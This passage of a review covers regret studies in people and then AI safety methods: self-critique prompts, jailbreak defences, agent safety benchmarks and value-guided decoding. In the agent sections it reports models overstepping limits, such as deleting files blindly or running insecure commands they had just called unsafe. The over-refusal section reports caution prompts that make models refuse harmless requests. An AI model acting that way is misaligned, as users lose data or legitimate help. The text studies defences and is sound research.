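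The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups. The first group saw that the next card would have been a 2, which would have won the round. The second saw that it would have been an 8, which would have lost it anyway. Both groups felt about equally bad, but the first felt more regret. When everyone reached 18 again in the next round, 44 per cent of the first group took another card (20 of 45), compared with 24 per cent of the second (11 of 45). Stopping was still the better choice, but many students abandoned it after one unlucky result.

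The second study tested whether this happens because regret makes people more anxious to avoid future regret. After the blackjack round, students played a different game with ten face-down cards. Nine of the cards were worth €0.50 each, and one wiped out all the winnings. Players could stop whenever they liked. The expected winnings from planning to turn over n cards are

0.5n × (1 − n/10)

which is highest at five cards, with €1.25.

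Students should have stopped early if the earlier regret had made them keener to avoid more of it, but carried on for longer if it had put them off stopping, the choice that had just lost them the blackjack round. The regret group turned over an average of 7.0 cards, compared with 6.2 in the group that had lost without regret and 6.0 in the group that had not played blackjack. The researchers had placed the losing card eighth, and 14 of the 25 students in the regret group reached it, compared with 5 of 25 in each of the other groups.

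Marcatto and colleagues conclude that regret directly discourages people from repeating the choice that led to it. Their result fits this explanation well, but students who had just lost by stopping might also have expected to regret stopping too soon again. The researchers consider this unlikely because, once a player stopped, the second game never showed where the losing card was. Each group had only 25 students, so the result needs repeating.

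Regret from dealing with one person can also affect how someone treats the next. Marcatto and colleagues describe an experiment by Zeelenberg and Beattie in which people offered another player a share of some money. Those who learned that they had offered 10 guilders more than necessary made a lower offer in the next round, even though the new player might have wanted more. Similarly, a person who once missed a deadline while waiting for an old folder's owner to reply might stop asking owners at all, even if asking is still the better rule.

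### Feeling regret without using it

Some people seem to feel regret normally but make little use of it when making decisions. *Psychopathic individuals exhibit but do not avoid regret during counterfactual decision making* (Baskin-Sommers, Stuppy-Sullivan and Buckholtz, 2016) studied 62 men aged 18 to 55. According to Quartz's *Psychopaths actually do feel regret, new research finds*, the men had shown signs of antisocial behaviour such as crime and bullying. A questionnaire measured their psychopathic traits, but none had a formal diagnosis of psychopathy.

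The men played a gambling game in which they repeatedly chose between two wheels. IBTimes UK's *Psychopaths feel regret, they just can't use it to adapt their behaviour* gives the possible outcomes as −210, −70, 70 and 210 points, with the probabilities marked on the wheels. The men also rated how they felt about the results. Those with high psychopathy scores felt at least as bad as the others when they learned that a different choice would have won more points. But when they chose a wheel, they took less account of how much they might regret it.

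Among men who played a gambling game, those whose choices were less sensitive to future regret had been in prison more often. How strongly they felt regret afterwards did not predict imprisonment, as Buckholtz explains in Harvard Gazette's *A revised portrait of psychopaths* (2017). The prison terms came before the game, so the study can't show that failing to anticipate regret led to crime. Time in prison may have changed how the men gambled.

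News coverage made the findings sound broader than they were. The reported measure was whether the men used information about possible regret when making a choice. The Neuroscience News headline, *Psychopaths Can Regret Bad Decisions, But Don’t Learn From Them*, suggests that they failed to learn from earlier mistakes, which is a different ability. The study measured regret over lost points, not remorse for harming anyone. Baskin-Sommers draws this distinction in the same article: "Regret is self-focused, whereas remorse involves another."

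*Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* used a trust game to study guilt towards another person. In the game, one player hands over money and a second player decides how much to return. The second players reported how guilty they would have felt if they had returned less. Those who scored higher on one psychopathy questionnaire tended to report less guilt (a correlation of −.33), and those who scored higher on part of it tended to return less money (−.26).

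The contrast with the gambling study is uncertain because it depends on the questionnaire. On the Self-Report Psychopathy scale, the type that Baskin-Sommers and colleagues used, the correlation with guilt was only −.09, which could easily be due to chance. The guilt in the trust game was also about an imagined act, so the experiment does not show how people behave after they have actually let someone down.

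Obsessive-compulsive disorder may be another case in which people feel regret but make little use of it. Gillan, Morein-Zamir and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Processing of Economic Action-Outcome Alternatives in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, expected patients to feel stronger regret than other people but to use it less in their choices. The review *Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases* reports this pattern. It also describes patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area just above the eyes, who felt less regret and did less to avoid it.

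### Regret in young people at risk of suicide

*Dissociated deficits of anticipated and experienced regret in at-risk suicidal individuals* (Ai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) used a similar game with 80 young adults who had experienced suicidal thoughts and 79 who had not. The groups had similar levels of depression, anxiety and hopelessness. In each of 80 rounds, participants chose between two wheels with two possible outcomes each. They rated their feelings on a nine-point scale after seeing their own result, and again after seeing the other wheel's result.

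The researchers estimated how much three things influenced each choice: the expected points, possible disappointment and possible regret. If the first wheel can pay x₁ or y₁ and the second x₂ or y₂, where x is the higher outcome on each wheel, their measure of regret is

R = (y₁ − x₂) − (y₂ − x₁)

Suppose the first wheel pays 70 or −70 and the second pays 70 or −210. Someone who chooses the first wheel can end up 140 points worse off than if they had chosen the second. Choosing the second can leave them 280 points worse off than choosing the first. R is the difference between these two amounts, 140, so a person trying to avoid regret should prefer the first wheel.

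Participants who had experienced suicidal thoughts gave possible regret about 23 per cent less weight in their choices than those who had not. They also felt less regret and relief. When the wheel they had not chosen would have paid 280 points more, their ratings fell by about 1.8 points in the model, compared with almost 2.0 in the other group. The two groups did not differ reliably in how much they tried to avoid disappointment.

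Both felt and anticipated regret were weaker in this group, so the study does not separate them as clearly as the word "dissociated" in its title suggests. The measure of regret is also hard to tell apart from expected value. Its formula simplifies to (x₁ + y₁) − (x₂ + y₂), which is twice the difference in expected points when every outcome has a probability of one half. In those rounds, a person avoiding regret and a person trying to win points would choose the same wheel, so only rounds with unequal probabilities can separate the two motives.

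### Whether anticipated or felt guilt matters more

The psychopathy study gives some support to Baumeister and colleagues' view that anticipation matters more than the felt emotion, because only the use of anticipated regret predicted imprisonment. The experiments with children suggest the opposite, because children who had felt regret chose better at an age when they probably could not anticipate it. Both the study and the experiments concern regret over points or prizes, whereas Sintov and Hurst studied guilt and found no difference between anticipated and experienced guilt. Their result counts against any general rule that one works better than the other, though a null result can't prove that the two are equally effective.

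Anticipated and felt guilt can also help at different times, which a single ranking would overlook. Anticipated guilt can save the first folder if the person realises somebody might need it. Felt guilt comes too late for that folder, but it can alert the person to a harm they had never considered and prompt them to look for a backup.

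## Self-critique before the answer

A developer can prompt a language model to consider possible harm before it acts, with an instruction such as "think about what could go wrong before you run a command". The model then writes a critique of its own plan. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, unlike Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment, which train a model to reason about its rules.

Prompting a model to critique itself before it answers can cut harmful behaviour by more than half, largely because it helps the model recognise harms it would otherwise miss. It also makes some models refuse harmless requests, and the benefit does not carry over to new conversations without the instruction.

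### From request to decision

In a full critique, the model restates the request, infers its likely purpose, lists the possible consequences, compares them with its rules, and then answers, asks a question or refuses. Suppose a user asks an agent for more disk space. They probably want room for new work, so losing their current work would defeat the purpose. The agent can restore files it has archived, but it can't recover unsaved files it has deleted. If its rules forbid destroying data without permission, it should archive the files that are clearly old and ask about the rest. Refusing would also protect the files but leave a harmless request unmet.

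The critique helps only if the model recognises the harm and then acts accordingly. Let n be the probability that it recognises the harm, u the probability of the harmful action when it doesn't, and r the probability when it does. The overall probability is

P(harm) = (1 − n)u + nr

Suppose the agent deletes unsaved files 20 per cent of the time when it overlooks the risk and 2 per cent of the time when it recognises it. If it recognises the risk in 80 per cent of runs, it deletes files in 5.6 per cent of all runs. Four of those 5.6 percentage points come from runs in which it overlooked the risk.

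Listing possible harms seems to work better as a separate step. In *SCOUT*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a checker for agents that operate a computer. When they asked GPT-5.6 Terra to list possible harms in a separate request, without any tools, it wrote an average of 1,642 tokens of reasoning per task. When a single prompt asked it to list the harms and then investigate them, it wrote only 204 before investigating. The checker scored 75.4 out of 100 for detecting unsafe runs with the separate request and 53.1 with the single prompt. The checker examined finished runs, but critiquing a plan also depends on a good list of what could go wrong.

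### Reminders and intention analysis

A fixed reminder to behave safely is the kind of prompt that takes the least compute. Intention analysis adds a step in which the model first writes down what the user really wants. The model then answers with that statement in its context and an instruction to follow safety policy. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training.

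| Model | Harmful answers, no defence | With a reminder | With intention analysis | Seconds per answer, without and with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0% | 48.0% | 2.9% | 10.2 → 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 60.0% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 168 → 198 |
| Llama3-8B | 13.8% | 0.13% | 0.06% | 7.4 → 10.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 6.1 → 8.3 |

Intention analysis made a large difference for Vicuna, but a plain reminder was nearly as good for the other three models. Intention analysis also made some models less helpful. On ordinary requests, a judge preferred Llama3's answers to reference answers 69.6 per cent of the time, down from 78.8 per cent without it. The harm figures may be too favourable, because for most of the attacks the researchers counted an answer as safe if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and a model can apologise and still comply.

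Agents have more opportunities to do harm because they take many steps. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested nine models on 90 computer tasks designed to lead an agent to pursue a goal blindly. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder containing two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files. Without any extra prompt, the models pursued the goal blindly in 80.8 per cent of tasks on average, and carried this through in 41.3 per cent.

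The researchers then tried a reminder to consider safety, privacy and feasibility, and a longer prompt that also told the agent to pause and reflect before each step. With the longer prompt, blind pursuit fell from 63.3 to 21.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4 to 44.4 per cent for GPT-4.1, but rose slightly for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The longer prompt usually helped more than the reminder alone, though the two worked about equally well for the Claude models. Every task was some kind of trap, so the experiment didn't measure how often the same prompts would stop an agent from doing a sensible task.

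### Predicting what an action will do

An agent can also predict the result of an action before taking it. *SafePred* (2026) describes a system that estimates the immediate and long-term risks of a planned action. Its failures suggest that such systems are limited by the quality of their reasoning and of the safety policy they apply.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on digital workflows and simulated household tasks. Each model both proposed actions and predicted their results. In one condition, the agent could request a prediction and was free to ignore it. In another, software obtained a prediction for each eligible action and blocked the action if it looked unsafe. The table gives scores out of 100 for the digital workflows. The safety score measures how well the agent stayed within limits on its tools,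 resources and information.

| Model | Safety: none / optional / required | Completion: none / optional / required |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

Required predictions made all four models safer on these tasks, while optional ones made two of them slightly less safe. On household tasks, required predictions raised the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe from 20.4 to 33.0 per cent for Gemini but lowered it from 28.3 to 21.2 per cent for GLM. Runs with required predictions also used about six times as many tokens as runs without predictions on digital workflows, and about three times as many on household tasks.

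Agents that could request predictions did so in only 25 to 47 per cent of digital workflows. They usually changed their action afterwards, but the change seldom made it safer. The predictions were also less reliable for later steps, and several models missed many more risks when they had to look beyond the next action.

Some of the safety gain did not depend on the content of the predictions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions for Qwen3.5-27B with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points while its completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 but completion fell to 13.7, and an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. Tests of predictive methods should therefore include a control condition with false predictions.

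### Before or after, on the same tasks

Chen and colleagues compared critique before the act with critique after it. Qwen3.6-35B served as both the agent operating a computer and the checker. Without any critique, 30.2 per cent of its runs were unsafe. In the main experiment, the checker examined each finished run. If it found harm, the software reset the computer and the agent tried again with a description of what it had done wrong. This reduced the share of unsafe final runs to 17.2 per cent. In a preliminary experiment, the checker judged each action beforehand and blocked the unsafe ones, and 19.8 per cent of runs were unsafe.

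The difference between 17.2 and 19.8 per cent is too small to show which method is better. All these rates match whole numbers of runs out of 116, which would put the two methods three runs apart. The agent with critique afterwards could also make several attempts, and the checker could inspect what had changed on the computer.

More importantly, the 17.2 per cent figure covers only the final attempt. The agent got no critique before its first attempt, so about 30 per cent of first attempts were presumably unsafe, and the reset erased the damage. Outside a test, some harm can't be undone, such as that from a sent email. For that kind of harm, the fairer comparison is between 30.2 and 19.8 per cent, which favours the check beforehand.

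The software put the feedback from a failed run into the agent's instructions for the next attempt, so the feedback also became an anticipatory signal. This resembles Baumeister and colleagues' theory that felt guilt works mainly by teaching people what to expect. However, *PreFlect* (2026), which concerns success at tasks rather than harm, argues for criticising plans beforehand, partly because a record of failed attempts and their fixes can clutter an agent's memory and disturb later decisions.

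### Overlooked harms and ignored warnings

Models often fail to recognise a harm because nothing prompts them to look for it. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to translate 94 hateful passages. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a harmful translation every time, but only 27.7 per cent of the time when told to do a safety check first. With the check, the rate for each of the other five models was below 5 per cent. The models' actions matched their own judgements of the passages in more than 93.5 per cent of cases.

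These models could recognise the harm but often didn't use that ability, much like the children in O'Connor and colleagues' experiments who used what they remembered only after someone asked them about it. It is debatable whether a model should refuse to translate hateful text at all, since moderators and historians need such translations. The comparison used only hateful passages, so it didn't measure how often the check would block harmless ones.

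A check of the request alone can miss a harmful aim behind innocent wording, so *SafeBehavior* (2025) also checks the answer. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) used requests whose harmful aim became clear only when the model combined information from different parts of a text. They varied how much reasoning GPT-oss-20b did and classified its responses.

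| Reasoning effort | Safe | Harm not recognised | Warned, but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Fu and colleagues emphasise that the model recognised harm more often, but it also seems to have acted on its warnings more often. If every safe response came from a run in which the model recognised the harm, then between low and high effort recognition (n in the formula) rose from about 27 to 87 per cent, and the share of those runs that complied anyway (r) fell from about 74 to 12 per cent. The assumption is generous, because the researchers also counted incomplete harmful answers as safe.

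Agents can correctly warn that an action is unsafe and then take it anyway. In one of Shayegani and colleagues' tasks, the model o4-mini wrote that giving every user full access to some files was insecure and recommended a safer setting, but then ran the insecure command. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 described a request to reserve 20,000 gigabytes on a 54-gigabyte disk as unsafe and unrealistic, but justified going ahead on the grounds that the user had asked for it.

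A model's written reasoning affects what it does, even if the model doesn't always follow it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that when researchers held a particular piece of reasoning fixed, the model became much more consistent about whether it refused or complied, so the decision was not complete before the reasoning began. But a sentence such as "the user asked for this" can also steer the outcome, so the part of the reasoning that matters may not be the warning.

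### Whether longer reasoning is safer

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to recognise harm, but also to find an excuse. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted attacks better when they reasoned more. The success rate of many attacks approached zero, with important exceptions. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the larger model GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses 27.0 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6 per cent at medium and 80.4 per cent at high. Going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning.

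In other experiments, reasoning before the answer made harmful answers more common. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful requests. Turning reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4 to 41.4 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3 to 35.6 per cent in the 14-billion model and from 30.9 to 41.5 per cent in the 32-billion model. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, attacks on DeepSeek-R1 models succeeded less often as researchers shortened the reasoning, and least often with no reasoning at all. On a benchmark with more adaptive attacks, shortening the reasoning had little effect until almost none was left.

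The type of model explains only part of the disagreement. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning can also help small open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but that the benefit reversed when attackers had access to the reasoning. *SafeChain* (2025) found that skipping, shortening and lengthening the reasoning each made models safer than their default.

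Training also affects whether a model's inclination to refuse lasts through its reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) estimated this inclination from models' internal activations. The inclination dropped sharply at the end of the reasoning in poorly aligned models, but little or not at all in well-aligned ones.

The content of the reasoning probably matters more than its length. According to *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models trained on short or template-based safety reasoning were about as safe as those trained on long reasoning. All three kinds of reasoning included analysing the problem, checking the policy and planning the response. The long reasoning mostly added other interpretations of the user's intent, such as curiosity, which rarely changed the verdict. Training without any reasoning gave worse results. For the disk-space agent, a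 few sentences about which files it can't recover may be enough.

### Needless refusals

A prompt that encourages caution can make a model refuse more harmless requests too. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested a safety prompt on 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that looked similar. The prompt raised refusals from 59.0 to 78.5 per cent for harmful requests and from 13.2 to 24.0 per cent for harmless ones. If one in ten sensitive-looking requests were harmful, the prompt would add about 20 correct refusals and 97 needless ones per 1,000 such requests.

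Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can show whether the prompt improved the model's judgement or just made it readier to refuse. Let H be the refusal rate for harmful requests and F the rate for harmless ones. The function z converts each rate into a position on a standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily. With the PsychoSafe prompt, d′ rises only from 1.34 to 1.50, while c falls from 0.44 to −0.04, so the prompt mostly made the model more likely to refuse. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports the same pattern for system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Some of these prompts included an instruction to ask one clarifying question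 when the user's intent was unclear, which inconveniences the user less than a refusal.

Reflection can also reduce needless refusals. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, prompted five models to reason about a request before answering. Some of the requests only sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Needless refusals fell from 48 to 32 per cent for Gemma1-7B and from 14 to 6 per cent for Llama-3-8B. All five models still complied with no more than 1 per cent of harmful requests.

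General encouragement to think seems to do much less. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that adding "Let's think step by step" had small and mixed effects on needless refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning changed their non-compliance rates by at most 1.5 points. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning mainly changed how the model refused, cutting the share of refusals without an explanation from 18.3 to 8.9 per cent. A critique that makes the model work out what the user wants is therefore more likely to prevent needless refusals than one that only urges it to think or be careful.

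### Removing the instruction

Prompted self-critique fails the strict removal test almost by definition, because it changes only the context. In their translation experiment, Chu and colleagues also told the models not to check for harm. This made little difference to most of them compared with giving no instruction about checking, which suggests that they did little checking by default. But GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful translations rose by 23.4 points, so it had apparently been doing some checking unprompted, which must have come from its training.

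Within a conversation, a critique can outlast the instruction that produced it, but a long task may push both out of the context, as seems to have happened to Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent. Developers can reduce this risk by having software repeat the instruction before each risky command. For the disk-space agent, the best time is just before the software runs a delete command. Most of the regret trials gave people no such reminder when they made their choice.

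## Value-guided decoding

In value-guided decoding, extra software estimates at each step how harmful the finished output is likely to be after each candidate token, and lowers the probability of tokens that lead to more harm. The method doesn't depend on the model acting on its own warnings.

In experiments, value-guided decoding makes models' answers noticeably safer without retraining. But how well it works depends on how accurately the software predicts harm from unfinished text, and new conversations are unprotected once someone turns the software off.

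### The value function

The estimate comes from a value function, which gives the expected harm of the finished text based on the text so far. Let h be the harm of a finished text, from 0 to 1, and let s be the prompt plus every token so far. Then

V(s) = E[h | s]

The average covers every way the original model could finish the text, each weighted by its probability. In the disk-space example, V is 0.21 before the agent chooses an action and 0.9 once it has committed to deleting unsaved files.

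*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) contrasts value models, which estimate how a solution will turn out, with reward models, which assess the steps already taken. The same distinction matters for harm. Suppose an agent usually deletes a folder after listing its contents. When it has only listed them, a reward model would give it a perfect score because it has done nothing wrong yet, but a value model would already give a high expected harm.

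### The reweighting rule

Since minimising harm alone would make the disk-space agent always ask the user, the new policy also has to stay close to the original one. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives token a the probability p(a) and the new policy gives it q(a), then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) ln[q(a)/p(a)]

This is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as the new policy favours tokens that the original model would rarely choose. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, derive the best trade between reward and closeness. With harm in place of reward, the aim is to minimise

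J(q) = Σ q(a)V(a) + (1/λ) KL(q‖p)

where V(a) is the expected harm after adding token a. A larger λ gives harm more weight. The best policy is

q*(a) = p(a) exp(−λV(a)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(a) exp(−λV(a)) over all tokens, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for V(a), which gives V(a) = (1/λ)[ln p(a) − ln q*(a) − ln Z]. Putting this into J cancels the terms in p and leaves

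J(q) = (1/λ)[KL(q‖q*) − ln Z]

The last term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the single best choice.

For the disk-space agent, treat each action as one choice and set λ to 3.

| Action | Old probability | Expected harm | exp(−3 × harm) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete unsaved files | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
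| Ask the user | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.680 |
| Archive files | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.741 | 0.222 | 0.302 |

Deletion falls from 20 per cent to about 1.8 per cent, and the policy's expected harm falls from 0.21 to 0.047. Archiving stays at about 30 per cent, so the agent still frees some space without waiting for the user. J is 0.10 for this policy, 0.21 for the original and 0.23 for an agent that always asks. With λ at 10, deletion almost disappears, but the agent asks 82 per cent of the time.

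If the developer removes the decoder, deletion returns to 20 per cent in new conversations.

The rule compares options, so it has no effect when all of them are equally harmful. If every action had an expected harm of 0.9, the factor exp(−2.7) would cancel out and the probabilities would stay the same. The rule is also optimal only for one token at a time, assuming that the original model writes the rest. Finding the best policy for whole texts would require summing over every possible continuation, which is far too much computation, as Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

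### Learning to predict harm from finished texts

To estimate the expected harm of an unfinished text, developers collect many texts finished by the original model and label each one for harm. They then train a second model to predict these labels from the unfinished versions, because nobody can label an unfinished text with its true expected harm.

One way to do this is temporal-difference learning, which moves the value of each state part of the way towards the value of the next. With a step size η, the update is

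V(s) ← V(s) + η[V(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the next state. For the last state before the end, the harm label takes the place of V(s′).

Suppose an agent first decides to clear a folder (the earlier state) and then types the delete command (the later state). The command destroys unsaved work, so a reviewer labels the result 1. The values of both states start at zero, the step size is 0.5, and each pass updates the earlier state first.

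| After pass | Earlier state: decides to clear the folder | Later state: types the command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The label, which is given after the act, affects only the command's value on the first training pass, but on the second it also partly affects the value of the decision that led to the command. A decoder that uses these values can then make that decision less likely, before the agent has typed anything dangerous.

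This example has only one bad ending, so both values keep rising towards 1. If other texts pass through the same states and end harmlessly, their labels of 0 lower the values. With many texts and small steps, each value settles near the average harm.

A simpler method trains the value function to predict the final label directly from every unfinished text. In the example, both states would reach 0.5 after one pass. Mudgal and colleagues tried this method and one that trains the value function on its own prediction one token later. When they used both to predict the length of an answer, the direct method was much noisier. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) used a version of temporal-difference learning in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, and showed that a more accurate value function guides the model better. Increasing the training data from 32,000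 to 96,000 examples cut the prediction error from 0.85 to 0.68 and raised the guided model's average reward from 0.29 to 0.41.

Using a scoring model trained only on finished texts is riskier. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can give arbitrary scores to unfinished texts, because its training does not determine those scores. In the extreme case, it scores every unfinished text as zero, so the scores do not affect decoding until the last token. They therefore also train the model on unfinished texts, giving each one the label of the finished text it came from.

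### Reweighting, filtering and choosing among whole answers

A decoder can use the same harm estimates in other ways. A filter forbids tokens whose expected harm is above a threshold and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Best-of-n sampling generates n complete answers and keeps the one with the best score. The table shows each method applied to the disk-space agent, assuming exact estimates.

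| Method | Delete | Ask | Archive | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.210 |
| Reweighting, λ = 3 | 1.8% | 68.0% | 30.2% | 0.047 |
| Filter, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.038 |
| Best of three plans | 0.8% | 87.5% | 11.7% | 0.019 |

Best-of-n has the lowest expected harm but makes the agent ask far more often, because it always selects asking over archiving, however small the difference in harm. The filter treats everything below its threshold alike, so asking and archiving keep their original ratio of five to three.

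Errors in the value function affect filtering and reweighting differently. If the value function gives deletion a score of 0.6 instead of 0.9, the filter still blocks it, while reweighting allows it 4.4 per cent of the time. If the score is 0.3, reweighting still halves the deletion rate to about 10 per cent, but the filter leaves it at 20 per cent. The filter is therefore unaffected by errors that don't move a score across the threshold, but it gives no protection against a harmful option whose score falls on the wrong side.

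### From Controlled Decoding to filtering

Mudgal and colleagues tested reweighting single tokens and choosing among short blocks of text. In the block method, the model writes several continuations of up to 32 tokens, the software keeps the one with the highest value, and the process repeats. Reweighting single tokens did little to make a small PaLM 2 model's answers more helpful and harmless. Choosing among blocks helped substantially, though less than choosing among whole answers. One token probably changes the expected result too little for a value function as noisy as this one to detect. It picked the better of two finished answers only 63 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

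The value function did work with a different PaLM 2 model without retraining. This matters to developers, who replace their models often.

Developers who use proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method, already have a value function, because the method trains one alongside the language model. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reuses it to guide decoding. Han and colleagues instead trained a separate value function on the original model's texts, and got better results guiding decoding one token at a time than Mudgal and colleagues had. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, Han's guided model did about as well as choosing the best of 128 answers, with less than a sixth of the computation.

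These methods also change answers that were already safe, which may alter their style or make their advice less useful. The filter in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, by Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), limits how often this happens.

### A filter with a limit on false interventions

Einbinder and colleagues label each finished answer safe or unsafe, so expected harm is the probability that the answer will be unsafe. Their paper sets a minimum probability of safety, which is equivalent to a maximum expected harm. The filter works as follows.

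1. The model draws a candidate for the next token.
2. The value function estimates the probability of an unsafe answer if the model adds that token.
3. If the estimate is at or below the threshold τ, the software accepts the token.
4. Otherwise, the model draws up to 39 more candidates, and the software accepts the first one that passes.
5. If none passes, the software uses the candidate with the lowest estimate.

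The value function is a small network that takes the language model's internal activations as input. The researchers trained it on 5,000 prompts from each dataset, with 16 or 24 answers per prompt.

A false intervention happens when the filter rejects a token in an answer that would have been safe without it. Let u be the probability that the original model answers a given prompt unsafely. If the value function is exact, the probability of a false intervention on that prompt is at most

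[(1 − τ)/τ] × [u/(1 − u)]

For a mix of prompts, the limit is the average of this expression over the safe answers.

Suppose u is 0.1 and τ is 0.5. The odds of an unsafe answer start at 1 to 9, and the filter acts only if they rise above 1 to 1, a ninefold increase. Among answers that turn out safe, the expected next value of these odds equals their current value. By Ville's inequality, a quantity with this property that never goes negative has at most a one-in-nine chance of ever reaching nine times its starting value. The filter therefore changes at most 11 per cent of the safe answers to this prompt, however long they are. This limit is about 3 per cent when τ is 0.8 and 44 per cent when τ is 0.2.

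Real value functions are inexact, and on the three test datasets the estimated probabilities were off by about 13 to 20 percentage points on average. The researchers therefore set the threshold τ by calibration. They collected safe answers from the original model, recorded the highest estimate of harm for each, and chose τ so that only a fraction α of these answers would trigger the filter.

The guarantee holds even for a poor value function, as long as new safe answers come from the same mix as the calibration answers. But it limits only needless changes, not the number of unsafe answers that get through. If the value function often gives safe answers high estimates, calibration has to raise the threshold, which lets more unsafe answers through.

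### What the filter achieved

The researchers tested versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma on prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, three datasets for safety training. They compared the filter with ordinary decoding and three other methods. Controlled decoding reweights a sample of candidate tokens. ARGS adds a weighted value to each token's probability and picks the highest total. CARDS accepts each candidate with a probability that depends on its value and on a target that changes as the answer gets longer. The filter and these three methods all used the same value function, so the comparison isolates the decoding rule.

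The filter kept answers much closer to the original model's than the other methods did at similar levels of safety. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about as good as theirs and sometimes better, though it was no better on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives its results on HH-RLHF, where 84 per cent of the original model's answers were harmless.

| Permitted false interventions (α) | Harmless | Helpful | Unchanged | Tokens per second |
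|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

The strictest limit on false interventions did not measurably improve safety. Under it, the filter changed about 17 per cent of answers. If the limit held, safe answers can account for only about 4 of those percentage points, so the filter apparently changed most of the unsafe answers without making them safe. This is plausible because a strict limit requires a high threshold, and a replacement token then only has to be slightly less risky than the one it replaces. To raise the share of harmless answers to 93.5 per cent, the researchers had to let the filter change up to 45 per cent of safe answers.

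A developer would want part of the fall in helpfulness, because the judge counted an answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, even when the user asked for help with a crime.

Changing one word can redirect a whole answer. When a user asked how to open all the fire hydrants in town, the original model warned against doing so without "permission" and then gave instructions for people who had it. The filtered version used "authorization" instead and then advised against opening the hydrants. A change can also make an answer less safe. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the original model moved on to legal alternatives, but the filtered version started to describe how to make one. With an exact value function, the filter can't make the average answer to a prompt less safe, but individual answers can still get worse.

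The same Llama model labelled the training answers and judged the results. It agreed with human labels on 256 of 280 examples, which is good, but the value function could still learn the model's labelling mistakes, and the same mistakes in judging could then inflate the results.

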